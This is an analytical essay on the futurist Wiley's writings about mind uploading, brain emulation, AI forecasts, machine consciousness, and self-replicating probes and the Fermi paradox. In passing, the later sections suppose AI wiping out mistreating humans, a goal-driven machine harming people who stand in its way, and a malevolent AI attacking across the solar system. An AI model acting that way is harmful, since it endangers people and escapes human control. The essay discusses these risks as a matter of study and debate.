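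Bonilla's first main objection is to the scan. A cubic millimeter of cortex contains about a billion synapses, and he sees no realistic way to record all of them in a living brain, in molecular detail, without disturbing them. Wiley replies that today's technology would have looked impossible to earlier generations and that nothing suggests a brain is too big a project. That is a fair answer to the claim that such a scan will never be possible, but Wiley doesn't explain how to do it. His work on preservation offered a better reply, which he doesn't use here. If technicians preserve the brain first, they can slice it without disturbing living tissue, though they would still need to show that preservation keeps enough of the molecular detail.

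Bonilla thinks the lack of a code is a bigger problem. Even with a complete scan, nobody would know how the brain turns its wiring into thoughts, so the data would be like a music CD without a player, or a recording of cave painters speaking a lost language. Wiley's best answer is that the meaning of a lost language was in the heads of its speakers, who are gone, whereas a brain contains its own player, and scientists can take it apart and watch it work. They can also find out by experiment how much detail matters. If a model built from whole neurons doesn't behave like the brain, they can add detail until it does.

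This shows that the code could be found, and Bonilla overstates his case when he says that researchers don't have the slightest clue about it. But the answer is stronger for brains in general than for one preserved brain. Researchers can learn the general rules from living animals and people, but they can't watch the preserved brain work. They would have little to check their model of it against unless somebody had recorded its activity or tested its owner before it was preserved.

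Bonilla's last major objection is that a mind depends on constant exchange with a body and its surroundings. Without them, he says, an upload could at most have something like dreams, and a convincing virtual world would have to be as complex as a universe. Wiley proposes giving the upload a robot body in the real world, so that no world has to be simulated. He leaves open whether a virtual body would be enough. A robot would provide the surroundings but only partly replace the body, because an emulated human brain would still expect signals from a human body.

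Bonilla also considers writing the scan into a blank living brain and finds it hopeless. Wiley rightly says that few people propose this. Wiley ends by calling uploading "inevitable" for anyone who thinks of the mind as a physical, functional pattern, but his arguments support only the claim that it is possible. Bonilla's "never" also goes too far, because Bonilla shows that the methods are missing, not that they can't exist.

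### How soon?

Wiley's public estimates of when mind uploading will be possible are loose. TechEmergence (2015) introduced its September 2015 interview with him by saying uploading might be possible "in the coming decades". Emerj reports that he was more cautious in the interview and called progress so far "the bare initial stepping stones". A month later he responded to a skeptical *New York Times* editorial with a post titled "Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think". In his 2018 essay on the pig prize, he expected engineers to solve the technical problems in "the coming decades, possibly centuries, but probably not longer than that".

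In 2018, Wiley explained his confidence by writing that the path to emulation needs only steady improvements to existing technology, mainly in scale. For brain mapping, this has held up well. Carboncopies (2025) describes a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons, and a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A map of the human brain is still far off, because the human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's brain and 30 million times the volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

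Turning brain maps into working models has gone less smoothly. In the 2015 interview, Wiley described OpenWorm, a project whose model of a roundworm's nervous system had driven a Lego robot. He said that asking whether anyone had uploaded the worm "doesn't mean anything in our current neuroscience". Ten years later, Carboncopies reported that no brain yet had a validated working model, even in animals with a few hundred neurons, and that the main obstacle had shifted from collecting data to building and validating models.

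Philip Shiu and colleagues have made progress on it by building a model of the fly brain from its wiring, with more than 125,000 neurons. They used the model to predict which neurons control feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed the predictions. To make such models easier to judge, Carboncopies is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge, the subject of its February 2025 workshop. Researchers will receive simulated scans of artificial brains and try to reconstruct how the brains work. The organizers, who know the answer, will score their reconstructions.

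The need for such tests became obvious in March 2026, when the chief executive of the company Eon Systems appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) explains that Shiu's brain model, which Eon used, only switched on movements that programmers had already built into the virtual body. Even random signals could have produced lifelike behavior in that setup. Carboncopies wants evidence that the model's neurons fire as a living fly's do, and that an upload carries the memories of one particular animal. This standard is stricter than the one in Wiley's reply to Bonilla, where he suggested that matching a brain's inputs and outputs might be enough.

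The Allen Institute, where Wiley now works, is fairly optimistic. Its *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human brain emulation "might happen in our lifetime". Wiley's range of decades to centuries includes that forecast and much slower ones.

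## What has he said about artificial intelligence?

Wiley has discussed artificial intelligence mostly in informal essays and magazine pieces written between 2001 and 2015. In a notice on his website, he warns that his views have changed and describes the old essays as the work of "a person who no longer exists". For example, in 2001 he thought people would be adding computers to their brains long before anyone could scan and copy a brain, but by 2019 he expected scanning and copying to come first.

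Wiley's views on current AI systems are unclear. His website's list of works has no entry on language models or AI regulation. Wiley (2024) promoted his latest novel on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, and his 2023 posts there were about uploading.

### The forecasts of 2001

In *Robots and Mind Uploading*, Wiley (2001) forecast the coming century, mostly decade by decade. He thought researchers would finally succeed at AI by letting programs learn and evolve instead of designing every part. He also thought computers with the raw power of a human brain were a few decades away, and estimated that a desktop computer in 2000 had perhaps a millionth of that power.

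He allowed himself an error of 20%, so a forecast 20 years ahead could be off by four years, though in the essay's summary he allows up to ten years. His modest forecasts for 2010 held up well. They included robot vacuum cleaners in homes, robots in warehouses, and cars that still needed drivers.

His predictions for 2020 were too optimistic. He expected a household robot that could wash the laundry, put away the dishes and mow the lawn, and robots that performed practically all surgery, mostly without human direction. Neither exists as of late 2026, and his 20% margin ran out in 2024. He was closer on driverless cars, which he thought might exist by 2020 unless safety concerns held them back. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but most cars still need a driver.

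He also expected fast-food workers, janitors and cashiers to lose their jobs first, while people moved into more creative and mental work. AI systems now do some of that mental work, such as writing software and proving theorems, but people still clean most buildings.

Wiley expected that by 2040 robots would do every job, including upper management, and would be conscious enough that forcing them to work would be a moral problem. He described two possible outcomes for 2050. If AI arrived before uploading and people refused to respect its rights, it might wipe them out. If uploading came first, people might enslave conscious machines forever. He thought the actual outcome would fall somewhere in between, but he expected AI to come first because he considered it easier.

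In the first of these futures, machines become dangerous because people mistreat them. Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have worried more about a machine that harms people because they stand in the way of its goals. Respecting the machine's rights would not help much against that. Wiley says less about the second future. He may have assumed that people who had become machines could control the other machines.

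### Hardware or algorithms?

Seven years later, Wiley considered hardware less important. In *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?*, Wiley (2008) argued that AI had become mainly a software problem, and that people would one day be embarrassed to learn how long they had owned computers capable of it. The Apple IIe was the family computer he had programmed as a child.

He compared the processing power of his Mac with that of a spider, measuring both in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The Mac had four processor cores running at 2.66 billion cycles a second, which he rounded to 10,000 MIPS. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated a spider at 10 to 100 MIPS, and Wiley read Kurzweil's charts as suggesting about 1,000. Bostrom thought Moravec's figure for the human brain might be 1,000 times too low. Wiley applied the same correction to the spider and got 100,000 MIPS.

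The Mac therefore had between 0.1 and 100 times an insect's computing power, but nobody could make it act like one. Wiley concluded that the algorithm was missing. He argued that the Mac's lack of a body didn't explain the failure, because the leading researchers wouldn't know how to program a perfect robotic housefly with a 2008 processor inside if somebody handed them one. A computer could also run a simulated insect in a virtual world, but none did so convincingly.

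Wiley also suspected that all the estimates were too high, because evolution gets stuck with bad designs. In the human eye, light has to pass through nerves before it reaches the cells that detect it, which loses some light and sharpness and leaves a blind spot. Natural selection can't turn the retina around, because a half-turned one would be useless. Squid and octopuses evolved their eyes separately and have the retina the right way round. If brains are full of such accidents, a well-designed program could match them with much less computing, perhaps orders of magnitude less. But the retina shows only that evolution can preserve a poor design, and is weak evidence of how much computing power a brain wastes.

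The progress of AI since 2008 is partly evidence against his view. Neural networks, whose basic training method dates from the 1980s, became far more capable once researchers had much faster computers and much more data. Better algorithms also helped, and they have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance, as Wiley would have expected. But in his thought experiment, a time traveler types a finished program into a 2008 computer, whereas a modern AI system has to be trained, which takes vastly more computing than using it once. Wiley also compared only speed. A standard Apple IIe had 64 kilobytes of memory, far too little to hold a modern language model.

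His narrower claim about insects has done better. Even Eon Systems' virtual fly needed programmers to supply its movements.

### Tools or people?

In 2011 the US defense research agency DARPA announced the 100 Year Starship project to encourage planning for interstellar travel. Wiley (2011) replied in *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel* that people would probably never leave the solar system in biological bodies, because human-level AI or uploading would arrive first.

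He reasoned that technologies have a natural order. If history ran many times over, the bow and arrow would come before the airplane in practically every run. He put AI and uploading decades ahead of starships because ordinary computing and brain research were already advancing both, while no expert was predicting when anyone would start building a starship. Once machines with human abilities exist, they make a better crew than humans because they need no food, air or gravity, and a ship could carry many minds and build robot bodies for them on arrival. Centauri Dreams' *A Machine-Driven Way to the Stars* (2011) praised his use of the history of technology. The order he predicted looks even more likely now, at least for AI.

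Wiley preferred uploads to AI as travelers because AI would be only "our tools", whereas an upload "is us". This is hard to reconcile with his 2001 essay. A machine with human-level abilities might be conscious, and he had called the forced labor of such machines an ethical dilemma.

He returned to machine consciousness in *Response to Susan Schneider's The Philosophy of 'Her'* (2014). Schneider had written about *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with an AI. She argued that nobody could be certain that such a program was conscious. Nobody can be certain about other people either, she added, but their brains are similar enough to our own to make it likely. Wiley agreed that consciousness can't be verified from outside, and concluded that people have to decide which features of a mind matter. In his view, the claim that a mind needs a biological brain can't be proved or disproved.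 He bases his own argument on the view that what matters is how a brain behaves, which means accepting that a machine might be conscious.

"Behavior" here could mean what a brain does inside or what its owner says and does, and the difference matters. A language model trained on human writing can talk fluently about feelings because people do, so its words alone are poor evidence that it has them. Wiley's openness to conscious machines is not unusual, though. According to *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade.

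In November 2014 Wiley published "'Interstellar' Might Depict AI Slavery" in *Humanity+*, about a film in which talking robots take orders from a human crew. The title recalls a worry he had in 2001. Wiley doesn't explain in the 2001 essay or the reply to Schneider how to tell when a machine deserves rights, or which rights it should have.

### Why has nobody visited?

Wiley's most technical work on intelligent machines concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people see no sign of other civilizations although calculations suggest that one could have colonized the galaxy by now. Wiley (2011) argued in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that researchers had made the puzzle seem easier to solve than it is by leaving out self-replicating probes.

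Such a probe would land in a new solar system, mine local material, build copies of itself and send them on. The builders would pay only for the first few. Earlier studies had found that probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a short time compared with its age of about 10 billion years. Wiley estimated how many should be in this solar system by multiplying four numbers:

- the societies that have ever existed in the galaxy, counting each colony separately (100,000 to 10 billion)
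- the fraction of them that send probes (at least a tenth)
- the missions each one launches (one to ten)
- the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth)

The result is between 100 and 100 billion probes. He called this absurd and meant it to show how serious the paradox is. The result depends heavily on the starting number of civilizations, which comes from other people's guesses. But if he had started from the lowest guess he cites, 300 civilizations, and multiplied by ten for colonies, the minimum would still have been three probes.

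The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that no wise civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a faulty copy might multiply without limit and consume the galaxy. Wiley replied that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He added that engineers who plan ahead should do better than evolution. The comparison makes a runaway probe look unlikely, but a single one could threaten everyone rather than killing one person, as a cancer does.

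He also accused the critics of "biological bias", the assumption that a machine must lack human intelligence and judgment. He says people should dismiss any disaster scenario about probes that would be unbelievable if brilliant, wise humans were exploring instead. This test helps answer critics who picture an advanced probe as a stupid machine. But it assumes that the probes would be wise as well as brilliant, and an intelligent machine could have bad aims.

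Other theories explain the silence by proposing that civilizations collapse. The engineer Colin McInnes calculated that a population growing at 1% a year would outgrow the space available to it after about 8,000 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light, and then crash. Wiley repeated the calculation at a more realistic 5% of the speed of light. He found that the population would reach its limit after about 7,000 years, within a radius of 15 light-years that contains only 52 stars. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum had similarly proposed that fast-growing civilizations collapse, leaving only slow-growing ones.

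Wiley objected that one overcrowded world can't easily ruin another. He used "interstellar transportation bandwidth" to mean the number of people who can move from one solar system to another in a given time. He imagined a starship that carries 200 colonists and takes 20 years to fuel, because its helium has to come from Jupiter's atmosphere. If the colonists were split evenly among four neighboring systems, each system would receive 50 newcomers every 20 years, hardly enough to cause a collapse. A society in crisis might also lose the ability to build ships, as the Easter Islanders did when they cut down the trees they needed for canoes.

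If colonies fail independently, each new one makes it less likely that they will all fail. If each has an even chance of dying out before it founds another, the chance that ten colonies all do so is about one in a thousand. This assumes that they don't share a fatal weakness, such as a dangerous technology brought from home. The example also fits badly with Wiley's belief that interstellar travelers will be computerized, since a ship could carry far more than 200 of them. He acknowledges that this would raise the bandwidth but leaves open whether it would be enough to spread a collapse.

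The paper doesn't rule out other civilizations. Wiley thought there might be unnoticed probes in the solar system, and recommended searching there and in other galaxies. He later leaned more firmly toward the view that intelligence is extremely rare in our galaxy.

A year later, the mathematician Martin Barlow built on the paper in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012). He cites Wiley's remark about biological bias and Wiley's comparison with cell division, and outlines a mission that could explore the galaxy in about 10 million years at 1% of the speed of light. But Wiley trusted very intelligent probes to recognize their own defective offspring, whereas Barlow suggests it might be better to limit their intelligence. His probes take instructions from Earth. Every 100 years the nearest ones request permission to continue, and they shut the project down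 if 1,000 years pass without approval.

Wiley also wrote "Persistence", a short story in which a self-replicating probe narrates its arrival in a new solar system. The story appeared in a Lifeboat Foundation anthology in 2015.

### Is AI too dangerous to build?

In *Cosmic Futurism*, Wiley (2013) includes comets, pandemics, nuclear war and gamma-ray bursts in his list of threats to humanity, but not AI. He ranks religious fundamentalism as the worst human-made threat. He thinks any species that invents computers will almost inevitably move from brains to computers, and he considers this good even if it amounts to extinction "through transformation, not disappearance".

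Wiley answered fears about AI in *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (2015), and posted a longer version in 2018. He argues that the universe can have a purpose only if it contains conscious minds, and that humanity has a duty to survive because intelligence seems rare. In his view, some disaster will eventually strike any species that stays in one solar system, and only computerized minds can practically travel to other systems. He therefore considers creating such minds one of civilization's most important goals. He prefers uploading to AI because uploading carries individual people forward, while AI would have to inherit their values.

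Wiley accepts that AI could threaten human survival and supports reasonable caution, but not a halt to its development. He says that a country that stopped developing AI would fall behind others, and that only a world-spanning power could enforce a ban. He doesn't discuss a treaty between rivals, which would be difficult but would not require a world government. He also argues that avoiding AI would be more dangerous in the long run, because it would leave humanity in one place.

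That is a reason to build AI eventually, but not to hurry. On a scale of millions of years, spending another century on safety work matters little compared with making a fatal mistake. Wiley could reply that waiting is also risky, because the worst dangers may be human-made and could strike much sooner than a comet.

Spreading out would also give little protection against AI itself. Wiley notes that a malevolent AI might attack targets throughout the solar system, and uses his bandwidth theory to argue that invasions between stars are unlikely. But the theory limits how many travelers can arrive, and a single self-replicating machine would be enough for an invasion.
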